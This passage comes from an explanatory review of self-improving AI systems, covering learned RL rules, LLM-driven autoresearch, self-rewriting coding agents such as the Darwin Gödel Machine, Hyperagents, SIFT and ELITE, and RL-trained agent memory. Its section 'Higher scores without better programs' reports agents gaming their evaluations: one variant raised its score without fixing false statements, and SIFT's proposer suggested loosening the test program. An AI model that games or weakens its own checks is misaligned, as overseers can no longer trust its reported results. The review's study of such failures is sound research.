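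These conditions were unusual for Disco103. Gaspard's agents were small, read the console's memory instead of the screen, and trained for 4 million steps, while the published Atari evaluation used 200 million. The comparison shows that a rule learned with a great deal of compute can perform worse than an older method on small problems, but it does not contradict the *Nature* results.

Gaspard also trained a new learning rule on 16 games that random neural networks had generated. The trained rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games tested but lost to DQN on most of them. Gaspard was limited to 225 million steps of experience to discover the rule, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57.

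*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examines how Disco103 adapts to change. The rule has an internal memory that persists from one update to the next. On Catch, a simple game with a paddle and a falling ball, agents learned well even when Luo multiplied all rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory after every update, they learned well only with factors from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore replaces some of the tuning an engineer would otherwise have to do when rewards are small.

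In another experiment, Luo reversed the controls of Catch partway through and found that the amount of old data kept made more difference to recovery than the learning rule. Disco103 led DQN by 0.516 in the area under the learning curve when DQN had a larger store of past experience, because DQN kept training on games from before the change. With stores of equal size, DQN led by 0.090, and when Luo emptied DQN's store at the moment of the change, DQN led by 0.315.

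### Language models that rewrite RL algorithms

A learning rule stored in a neural network is hard to read. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) kept the rule as ordinary code and had a language model rewrite it. The model could edit five parts of an RL algorithm, such as how it calculates learning targets or encourages exploration. It first changed one part at a time and later several together.

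Fully testing 230 candidate algorithms would have taken an estimated 1,330 GPU-hours. Li and colleagues cut this to about 87 by training every candidate briefly, running the better ones for longer, and running only the last five for the full million steps.

The rewritten algorithms beat their starting versions on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gains were 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN, which are all standard reinforcement learning algorithms. However, Li and colleagues had written those starting versions themselves. When they started from well-tuned open-source versions of SAC instead, the median gain over nine tasks was 2.6%.

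On four of those nine tasks, the algorithm evolved from the weaker start was still worse than the unmodified open-source one. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, evolution raised the score from 5,094 to 9,054, but the unmodified open-source algorithm scored 11,002. Much of the large gain therefore came from catching up with good engineering.

Chance also affects such results. On a task where a robot arm must pick up an object, the average score rose from 7 to 965, but the 965 is the average of three runs that scored 2.9, 3.9 and 2,887.

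### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, created the autoresearch program that Wijaya adapted. After each edit to the training script, the agent trains a small language model and checks the score. It keeps the edit if the score improved and otherwise undoes it.

In March, Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy had let the agent run for two days. It carried out about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes made training a larger model 11% faster. Some of the gain therefore carried over to a larger scale, where tricks found on small networks often fail.

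Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the established field of automated machine learning. Karpathy answered that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from previous experiments and look things up on the internet. His run doesn't show who was right, because nobody had tested an ordinary optimiser on the same problem with the same budget.

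### Agents against ordinary optimisers

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in the same month, in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They gave nine methods 24 hours of GPU time each to improve Karpathy's small language model, and repeated every run with three random seeds. Each trial trained the model for five minutes.

Most methods could change only 14 settings, including the number of layers, the batch size and four learning rates, but the code-editing agent could change anything in the script. The score is in bits per byte of text, as in Wijaya's study, so lower is better. Karpathy's original settings scored about 0.991.

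| Method | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur (hybrid) with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings, with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 1% |

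Ferreira and colleagues concluded that code editing narrows the gap to the classical methods without closing it. With the small open model Qwen, the gap is clear. With Opus 4.6, it is 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, which is too small to tell from three runs which method is better. The timing also excluded the time the language models took to respond, which favoured them.

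The paper attributes much of the difference to running out of memory, which wastes trials. One language-model method, LLAMBO, ran out of memory in 48% of its trials even though it could see its earlier failures. Random search, which doesn't learn from earlier trials, did so in 56%. The agent limited to 14 settings almost never ran out of memory but still hardly improved on Karpathy's original settings. Its changes were on average about a seventh as large as TPE's, so it stayed close to where it began.

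Centaur combines the two approaches. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. On 30% of trials, a language model is given the proposal, CMA-ES's mean (μ), step size (σ) and covariance matrix (C), the five best trials and the 20 most recent ones. The model can replace the proposed settings with its own, and nearly always does. CMA-ES learns from the result of every trial, including those where the language model chose the settings.

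In one trial, CMA-ES suggested a batch size of 61 and an attention pattern that reaches far back in the text at every layer. The language model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware, and chose short-range attention, which saves memory. The trial set a new best score. CMA-ES works only with numbers and has no prior information about hardware or memory use.

The model's own proposals were not especially successful, though. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, it made 32% of the proposals and produced 25% of the new best scores. It may have helped more by stopping CMA-ES from settling in a poor region, since the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.0036 for CMA-ES alone to 0.0005 for Centaur with Qwen. When Qwen chose the settings in 80% of trials, the average score worsened to 0.9902.

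By May 2026, Ferreira and colleagues had extended the comparison to between five and eight runs per method and added two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. TPE and the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 now tied, with averages of 0.9755 and 0.9753. The newer models did no better at editing code, with 0.9790 for Opus 4.7 and 0.9800 for Sonnet 4.6. When restricted to the 14 settings, Opus 4.7 reached 0.9752, far better than Qwen's 0.9904. The restricted agent had therefore done poorly because of the small model, not the restriction.

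Centaur with Opus 4.6 still had the best average, 0.9738, but its advantage over TPE was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). With either of the newer models, Centaur did slightly worse than TPE.

A strong language model is therefore about as good an optimiser as TPE on a problem with a short list of numerical settings, but TPE is far cheaper to run. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) similarly found that CMA-ES slightly outperformed a language model on continuous settings. The language model's advantage is its knowledge of how networks are built. A tool system could display that knowledge as advice, but a person would then have to approve a trial every five minutes, day and night. TPE also runs without approval, so most of the benefit of acting without a person was available before language models.

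### Stronger models on a longer test

Code editing should matter more when no one has listed the useful changes in advance. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 language models tried to speed up the training of a 124-million-parameter network. The score was the number of training steps needed to reach a fixed loss. The agents started from a script that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up the record.

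Claude Fable 5 came closest, with 2,726 steps after almost nine days, which closed 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%. These are each model's best results, usually out of three or more runs, so typical runs would have done worse. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed only about 41% of the gap.

None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method, and nearly all of them had similar ideas. The stronger models were better at experimenting. They reran experiments with borderline results using several random seeds before deciding, while weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run or a crash caused by their own bug. The stronger models also returned to rejected ideas once the rest of the script had changed. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that helped when combined, even though each was harmful on its own.

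Some agents improved how they measured results. In 42 runs, they discovered that training twice with the same seed gives slightly different results, because GPUs are not perfectly deterministic. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent could detect small improvements by comparing two scripts on the same seed, without doing more training runs.

Prime Intellect did not test an ordinary optimiser. TPE would have been impractical, because someone would first have had to write every possible change to the script as a setting with a list of values. A language-model agent, unlike the older methods, can edit the script without this step.

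### Training the agent on its own experiments

In all of these tests, the language model was frozen, so it could use earlier experiments only by reading their results. *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) describes a version of autoresearch that also trains the agent. Each edit to the script is an action, the improvement in the score is the reward, and PPO updates the agent's parameters after each experiment. A second program monitors the loss during training and stops runs that look hopeless, which allowed about 35% more experiments per hour.

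After one night, their agent had reached 2.681 bits per byte, compared with 2.734 for a language model without RL, 2.791 for random search and 2.847 for the original script. I would not put much weight on these figures. The original script in Ferreira and colleagues' version of the task scored about 0.99, and nothing in the description explains such a large difference. Jain and colleagues also say they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, whose parameters Anthropic has not released. The model without RL was GPT-4o, so even if the scores were correct, we couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from RL and how much from using a different model.

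The proof that the search converges on the best possible script adds little, because it assumes that every experiment has at least some fixed chance of improving on the current best. Random search would also converge under that assumption.

The design is closer to self-tuning than autoresearch is, because the agent's experiments change its own parameters. But the agent edits the small model's learning rate, not its own, and Jain and colleagues set the hyperparameters of the agent's PPO training by hand.

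## Agents that rewrite their own program

An agent that can edit a training script can also edit the code it runs on, since both are text files. The edited program then makes the next edit, which is the most demanding form of self-design. The idea is older than language models, and its best-known version, the Gödel machine, required a mathematical proof before every change.

### The Gödel machine

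The Gödel machine, as Schmidhuber (2003) described it in *Gödel Machines*, starts with two components. One acts in the environment and may be an ordinary RL algorithm, and the other searches for proofs. Both serve a utility function, usually the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(*s*, Env) = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, Env]

Here *s* is the state of the machine, including its program, Env is the state of the environment, *t* is the current time and *T* is the end of the machine's lifetime.

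The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the cost of each operation, the known facts about the environment and the initial program. It generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove, for each one, that running it now would bring more utility than leaving the program alone. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

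The theorem covers more than the immediate gain, because a program left alone keeps searching and may find a better rewrite. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 point per step. One rewrite would raise this to 1.2 points per step, for a total of 1,200, but delete the proof searcher. If the current program would find a rewrite worth 1.5 points per step after another 100 steps, leaving it alone is worth 100 + 900 × 1.5 = 1,450 points. The theorem is then false for the first rewrite, so the machine cannot prove it and keeps searching. Schmidhuber showed that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching.

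Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must ignore any change that it cannot prove is an improvement. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system containing arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would not find every good rewrite even with unlimited computing time. A real machine would also miss rewrites whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber replied that people cannot do much either when no proof exists, but engineers improve software every day by trying a change and measuring the result, without proving anything.

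### Testing instead of proof

When an agent is built on a language model, there is no practical way to prove that a change to its program will improve it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests. The tool may help in one setup but confuse the agent in another, depending on how the model was trained. A proof would need axioms that predict what the model will write, and nobody has such axioms.

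Their system therefore tests each rewrite on a set of programming tasks. Ren and colleagues describe an earlier example of such testing, Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which let a policy modify itself and undid modifications that did not raise its long-term rate of reward.

A test is weaker evidence than a proof because it covers only a sample of tasks, often a small one. If an agent can solve half of all tasks, its score on 60 of them has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a child that scores five points above its parent may be no better. Testing how well the new program works now also doesn't measure how well it will rewrite itself later, which the Gödel machine's theorem takes into account.

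### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from one simple coding agent. In the main experiment, this agent ran on a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. The system then repeated the following steps 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few children have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
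2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes one general improvement to its code.
3. The parent makes that change in a copy of its code, which becomes the child.
4. A fixed program tests the child on 10 tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the most promising children get 200 in all.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

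On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best agent solved 50.0%. In a second experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks in Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The best agent scored 38.0% on the Polyglot tasks that guided the search, about seven points more than on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about the same on both, so those tasks were not easier in general. Picking the best of many agents on a small set of tasks favours agents that happened to do well on that set. The 50.0% score on SWE-bench Verified also comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

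These scores are from 2025. In February 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The rise from 20% to 50% is still informative because the same model solved the tasks before and after, so seeing a problem in training could have helped the first agent as much as the last.

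Most of the edits were sensible engineering. The agents learned to view specific lines of a file and to replace a single string instead of the whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a language model pick the best. These changes also helped when the agents ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot.

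Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time to see which parts mattered. In one version, the first agent made every edit, so improved agents never edited anything. Scores rose at first, then levelled off. This is the study's best evidence for self-design specifically, because the model, the archive and the tests stayed the same. An agent with a better editing tool is apparently better at editing itself.

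The other version had no archive, and each agent edited only the latest working one. A bad edit made further progress harder, because the system couldn't go back. In the full system, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

### Making the editor editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that fixing software and rewriting an agent are both programming, so practice at one helps with the other. Getting better at writing poetry would not help an agent edit its own code. The system also uses a long prompt, written by people, that the parent agent follows to diagnose its failures and can't change.

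*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the editing procedure inside the program that the agent may edit. A hyperagent has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent had almost no guidance. Its prompt told it to modify any part of the code, and it also received the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left.

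The researchers tried this on two kinds of task besides programming. In paper review, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In reward design, it wrote a reward function that an RL algorithm then used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward during the search but raise its torso as high as possible in the final test, so the agent had to write a new kind of reward.

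The table shows median scores on tasks kept out of the search, from five runs of 100 rounds for each evolving system. The paper-review score is the fraction of correct predictions.

| System | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with a prompt adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
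| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zeros in paper review are misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. Even a coin toss would have scored well above zero. Part of the rise to 0.710 therefore came from learning the correct format. A fairer comparison is the existing automated reviewer designed by humans, which scored 0.630. That score falls within the 95% confidence interval for hyperagents, 0.590 to 0.750.

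In reward design, the human-written function rewarded height, and the robot learned to stand as tall as it could. The hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump.

Hyperagents did significantly better than the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine, but their lead over the version with an adapted prompt was not significant on either task. Letting the system change its own editor therefore replaced the work of adapting the prompt by hand, but it is less clear that it produced better results. Hyperagents had no advantage in programming, where their score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly the same gain as with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

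### Does the editor itself get better?

A meta agent that never changes can still produce better task agents, so a rising task score doesn't show that the meta agent has improved. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the meta agent separately. They held it fixed, let it produce 50 new task agents, and used validation tasks to choose the best one. They call that agent's gain over the starting agent on the test improvement@50, or imp@50. The test used a new kind of task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems.

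The first meta agent, starting from scratch, achieved a median imp@50 of 0.0, while hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and reward design achieved 0.63. The researchers then transferred the two halves of the program, the meta agent and the task agent, separately to find out which was responsible. The evolved meta agent alone achieved 0.62, with at least 0.55 in each of five runs, and the evolved task agent alone achieved 0.10.

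The editing procedure had therefore learned something that carried over to a new subject. Part of this may simply have been how to fix a formatting error, since one again caused the starting agent to score zero, and an editor that had dealt with this problem in paper review would have a head start. However, agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine with the adapted prompt had faced the same two tasks, and their imp@50 was 0.0.

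Earlier experience helped less in longer runs. When the meta agent could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 after 200 rounds and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. A meta agent without earlier experience could thus learn most of the same skills during the run.

Zhang and colleagues credit the transfer partly to two additions that no one had asked for, a performance tracker and a memory. The tracker recorded each generation's score and compared the average of the last five with the average of the five before. The memory stored conclusions in words. In one note, the agent wrote that generation 55 had been the most accurate at paper review, at 63%, but too harsh, while generation 64 was more balanced and slightly less accurate. It suggested combining the two. After a later note that generation 66 was accepting 94% of papers, the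 next edit added explicit grounds for rejection.

### What stayed fixed

A hyperagent could change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow, including how often it called the language model. It could not change the following:

- the language model
- the tasks
- the program that scored the answers
- the number of rounds
- the rule for choosing parents, except in a preliminary side experiment

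Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to stop agents from tampering with their own grades, and to keep the runs comparable. They write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Self-acceleration would require each improvement to make the next one come faster, which the experiments did not show. The evidence supports the narrower claim that an editor can improve over 100 rounds and that some of the improvement is useful elsewhere.

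### Choosing which version to edit

The rule for choosing parents matters because each round edits only a few of the agents in the archive. Hyperagents used a rule similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. It gives each agent the weight

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*q* − *c*))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *q* is the agent's score, *c* is the average score of the three best agents and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent's chance of selection is its share of the total weight.

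Suppose *c* is 0.45. An agent that scores 0.50 and has four children gets a weight of 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.12. One that scores 0.30 but has no children gets 0.18 × 1 = 0.18, so the system is more likely to edit the weaker agent.

This rule still uses an agent's own score to predict what its descendants will achieve. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) reports that the two often differ, since an agent may be good at solving tasks but poor at producing better versions of itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates an agent by the results of its whole family, meaning the agent and all its descendants. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the program adds up each family's successes and failures, uses these totals to draw a plausible success rate at random for each family, and edits the agent whose family has the highest draw.

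Suppose agent X solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 10 of 40, while agent Y solved 4 of 10 and its descendants solved 25 of 40. X scored higher on its own, but with descendants included, X's total is 16 of 50 and Y's is 29 of 50, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine will usually edit Y. This partly restores a feature of Schmidhuber's theorem, in which a program's value includes the rewrites it will make later. A new agent has no descendants, so the machine must at first score it on its own results.

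Liu and colleagues kept this way of choosing parents but changed the evidence the parent receives. Earlier systems showed the parent one failed attempt. Their Mendel Gödel Machine can show it two attempts at different tasks, or an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch. For example, if one fault caused failures on two tasks, and the tasks each used ten of the agent's functions but shared only three, the fault must be in one of those three.

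With a frozen 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8% to about 93% after 24 edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same number of edits and tests. The score fell to 79.7% without the comparisons between tasks, and to 74.6% without the comparisons between branches. Liu and colleagues could do only a few repeated runs, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

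### The cost of testing

Testing takes most of the time and money. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench lasted about two weeks. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, put the cost of such searches at more than $22,000. In their cheaper setup, producing a child agent cost about $0.12 and testing it on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6.

Their system, SIFT, has a language model judge each child before the tests finish. The judge reads the code of the child and of one earlier agent and picks the better of the two. It makes up to ten such comparisons per child, at about four cents each. The program then fits a Bradley–Terry model, in which each agent *i* has a strength θ*i* and beats agent *j* with probability

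P(*i* beats *j*) = θ*i* / (θ*i* + θ*j*)

If A wins three out of four comparisons with B, its strength is three times B's. If B also wins three out of four against C, then A is nine times as strong as C, and the model predicts that A would win nine comparisons out of ten. This lets the program rank agents that the judge never compared directly. It edits highly ranked agents without waiting for their test results and tests the most promising ones first.

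Within 30 edits and five hours, SIFT produced an agent that scored 35.1% on Polyglot with o3-mini. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 30.7% after 80 edits. Three more SIFT runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The judge was GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than the one solving the tasks. SIFT scored 31.6% with the weaker GPT-5-mini as judge and 29.8% with no judge. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that much of SIFT's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine came from the stronger model's help.

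A second experiment shows how unreliable a small test can be. The first agent solved 29.2% of TerminalBench, a set of long command-line tasks. The agent with the best score in the search had solved 19 of 50 tasks, but it averaged 28.1% over three runs of the full benchmark. The judge's favourite had solved 18 of 50 and averaged 36.7% on the full benchmark. The judge had read the top-scoring agent's code and found that its main new feature, a program for checking answers, was switched off by default. This was a single search, but it illustrates how reading an agent's code can reveal problems that its score doesn't show.

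*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that uses no task tests. In each round, ELITE proposes seven improvements and implements each one in a separate copy of the same parent program. It then reads the seven programs, identifies which changes are compatible, and writes one child that combines them. Simple checks test whether the child compiles, starts and can call its tools. If it fails, the parent is kept for the next round.

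The table shows the percentage of tasks each system solved, averaged over three runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All three systems started from the same agent.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.7 |
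| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.9 |

The two older systems used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search, and their gains there hardly carried over to the other benchmarks. Overfitting to those tasks can explain only part of this pattern, because a better scaffold probably raises scores more on SWE-bench Pro than on the other benchmarks. ELITE received no results on those tasks, and it also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than elsewhere.

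ELITE still depends on its simple checks. Without them, its score on SWE-bench Pro fell to 59.4%, slightly below the first agent's. In one run that the researchers examined closely, six of the first seven copies scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the other scored 3.3%. The method also works with a recent model and a better starting point. With Claude Opus 5.5 and an established coding agent, its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, and its scores on the other two benchmarks rose by 8 and 6 points.

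In a sense, SIFT and ELITE return to Schmidhuber's approach, because they judge code by reasoning about it before running it on tasks. But a language model's opinion lacks the guarantee of a proof, and ELITE's scores sometimes fell from one accepted version to the next.

### Higher scores without better programs

An agent that edits its own code can also raise its score without doing the task better. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine on reducing the language model's false statements, one variant scored better without solving the problem.

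Fu and colleagues observed a milder form in SIFT, where the part of the system that proposes improvements sometimes suggested loosening the test program, for example by allowing more time or retries. They blocked such changes by limiting which files an agent could write to, and none entered their final results. Hidden test tasks also offer some protection, since agents cannot tune themselves to tasks they never see. But an agent can still exploit flaws in the tasks used during the search, and scores on those tasks decide which agents get edited.

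### Search without reinforcement learning

None of these systems trains its language model with RL. Test results affect only which program gets edited next and what information the editor receives. Eighty rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine change the scaffold Σ but not the parameters θ. In the robot experiment, RL trained the robot's controller, not the hyperagent's own model.

The ideas for improvements therefore come from what the model learned before the search began and from the logs and notes it can read. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own training script and retrain the model, but they left this out because of the computing power it would require. A frozen model may also limit what a better scaffold can achieve. For instance, in Zhou's *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), rewriting the scaffold did not improve results on a game that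 was beyond the model's ability.

A system that edits itself can sometimes wait for a person to approve each change. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 edits in two weeks, about six a day, so a person could have reviewed each one. This would be harder with ELITE, which attempted about 16 edits an hour. The results of the edits are a clearer reason to use agents. A tool system that displays one answer and stops has no use for a better way to edit files or a second attempt after a failed test, although it could use the checklists that the hyperagents wrote for reviewing papers.

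## Long-term memory that the agent controls

The notes that hyperagents kept about earlier generations helped because later rounds could read them. A language model has no such store of its own. Its parameters stay fixed after training, and each new task starts with an empty context window, the limited text that the model can consider at once. Developers have long attached memories to language models and written rules for filling them. Since 2025, several research groups have used RL to teach agents what to store.

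### Where an agent can keep information

An agent can keep information in its parameters, its context window or an external memory. The parameters hold what the model learned in training, but adding a fact to them takes more training, which can disturb other knowledge. The context window holds the text of the current task word for word, but once it is full, older text must be removed. An external memory, such as a folder of files or a list of sentences, can grow far larger than the window and outlast the task, but the model can use an entry only while a copy of it is in the context window.

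Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe such a memory as a state M that changes through three operations:

M′ = F(M, φ), M″ = E(M′), m = R(M″, *o*, Q)

F forms new entries from the agent's recent experience φ. E revises the store, for instance by merging duplicates or resolving conflicts. R retrieves a passage *m* that suits the current observation *o* and the task Q.

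A database that other people wrote offers the agent only R. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for example, a program looks up passages in a fixed collection and adds them to the prompt. The agent can search the collection but does not control what it contains. With F and E, the agent's earlier choices determine what it can find later.

### Smooth memories and discrete choices

Ordinary gradient training cannot teach a network which memory slot to write to. If the network picks slot 3, a tiny change in its parameters either leaves that choice the same or makes it jump to another slot, so the loss has no useful slope. Researchers found two ways around this problem within about a year.

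The Neural Turing Machine, which Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka of Google DeepMind published in 2014, makes the choice smooth. It reads and writes every slot at once, to different degrees:

*r* = Σi *w*i Mi

Mi ← Mi (1 − *w*i *e*) + *w*i *a*

Here *w*i is the weight on slot *i*, *r* is what the network reads, *e* is how strongly it erases and *a* is what it adds. The weights sum to one.

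If two slots contain 4 and 10 and have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the network reads 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6. If the weights shift to 0.8 and 0.2, it reads 5.2, so training can measure how the weights affect the result and adjust them. But writing is also spread across the slots according to their weights. With the original weights, full erasure (*e* = 1) and a new value of 7, the first slot changes from 4 to 0.4 + 6.3 = 6.7 and the second from 10 to 9.7.

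The Neural Turing Machine learned from examples to carry out simple procedures such as copying and sorting. Its successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer of 2016, also tracked which memory slots were free and the order in which it had filled them. After training on random graphs, it could find routes on a map of the London Underground. Both designs access every slot at each step, so they need more computation as the memory grows, and both require the memory to be part of the network's own calculation.

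In 2015, Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever kept the choices discrete and trained their network with REINFORCE. The network moved step by step along an input tape and a memory tape, sampling each move, and the reward depended on whether its output was right. REINFORCE works with any kind of memory, but its learning signal is noisy. The network learned short exercises, such as reversing a string, through a curriculum that began with easy cases.

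Today's agents keep their memories in text files and databases. Deleting a sentence from a file is not differentiable, so their designers have followed Zaremba and Sutskever in using reinforcement learning to train agents to manage their memory.

### What unlimited memory adds in principle

A language model with a fixed context window and no randomness can be in only a finite number of states, so it cannot carry out some computations. In 2023, Dale Schuurmans showed that an external read-write memory removes this limit. He connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to a memory of named values. A short program fetched a prompt from the memory, passed it to the model and stored the values that the model's reply assigned.

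Schuurmans wrote prompts that made the model follow the rules of a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program if its tape is long enough. This one has 15 states and two symbols, so it has at most 30 rules. Schuurmans checked the model's reply in each case. Longer computations only repeat these cases, so the system can simulate any computer without changing the model's parameters.

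The proof doesn't show whether a model can work out for itself which facts are worth storing. Schuurmans wrote the rules, and the model only had to carry out one simple instruction at a time, so a lookup table with 30 entries could have replaced it. The computing power comes from the loop and the unlimited memory.

### Memory-R1

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, trained a language model to make that decision in long conversations. A model extracts facts from each turn of the conversation, and a program retrieves related entries from the memory. A second model, the memory manager, then chooses one of four operations:

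- add a new entry
- update an existing entry
- delete an entry
- do nothing

A third model, the answer agent, uses the resulting memory to answer questions about the conversation. The manager's reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to label the right operation.

In one test conversation, Andrew had adopted a dog called Buddy, and the memory contained two entries about the dog, one on the adoption and one on their walks. In a later session, Andrew mentioned that he had named his new puppy Scout. An untrained manager treated the new name as a contradiction, deleted both entries about Buddy and added one about Scout. The trained manager made a single update, which kept the sentence about Buddy and added that Andrew later adopted another dog named Scout.

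Suppose training includes the question of how many dogs Andrew has. Memory-R1's better version learns with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several operations from the same starting point and compares their rewards:

A*i* = (*r*i − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

If two of four samples merge the facts and lead to the answer "two", while the other two overwrite the fact about Buddy and lead to "one", the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each merge gets an advantage of +1 and each overwrite gets −1. The update then makes merging more likely, as in REINFORCE.

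If the only question were about the new puppy's name, all four samples would get a reward of 1, every advantage would be zero, and the manager would learn nothing from the example. Adding a separate entry about Scout would also lead to the right count if the program retrieved both dogs' entries. The reward therefore trains the manager to keep facts needed to answer the questions, but hardly depends on whether the rest of the memory is tidy or accurate. In another example that Yan and colleagues present as a success, the trained manager recorded that a woman was allergic to "most reptiles, including turtles and cockroaches", although cockroaches are insects.

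Yan and colleagues trained Memory-R1 on 152 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, and tested it on 1,307 others. Using Llama 3.1 8B, Memory-R1 answered 62.7% correctly, as judged by a language model. Mem0, a system with the same four operations but no training, scored 45.7%. A version of Memory-R1 that imitated the decisions of GPT-5, a much stronger model, scored 58.8%, so imitation produced about three quarters of the gain over Mem0. Training with PPO instead of GRPO gave a score of 57.5%, slightly below imitation.

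Part of the gain came from reading the memory better. Yan and colleagues also trained the answer agent, which picks out the relevant entries from 60 retrieved ones, and this training alone raised the score from 47.8% to 62.7%. The skills carried over to some extent to a different benchmark, LongMemEval, where the score rose from 44.2% to 55.4% without further training. With another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 53.2% to 57.8% under GRPO but fell to 47.4% under PPO.

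Memory-R1 affects only its own memory store and the answers it displays, so it could run inside a tool system in Karnofsky's sense. A person who wanted to approve every write would have to review hundreds for a single long conversation.

### Crediting a write that pays off later

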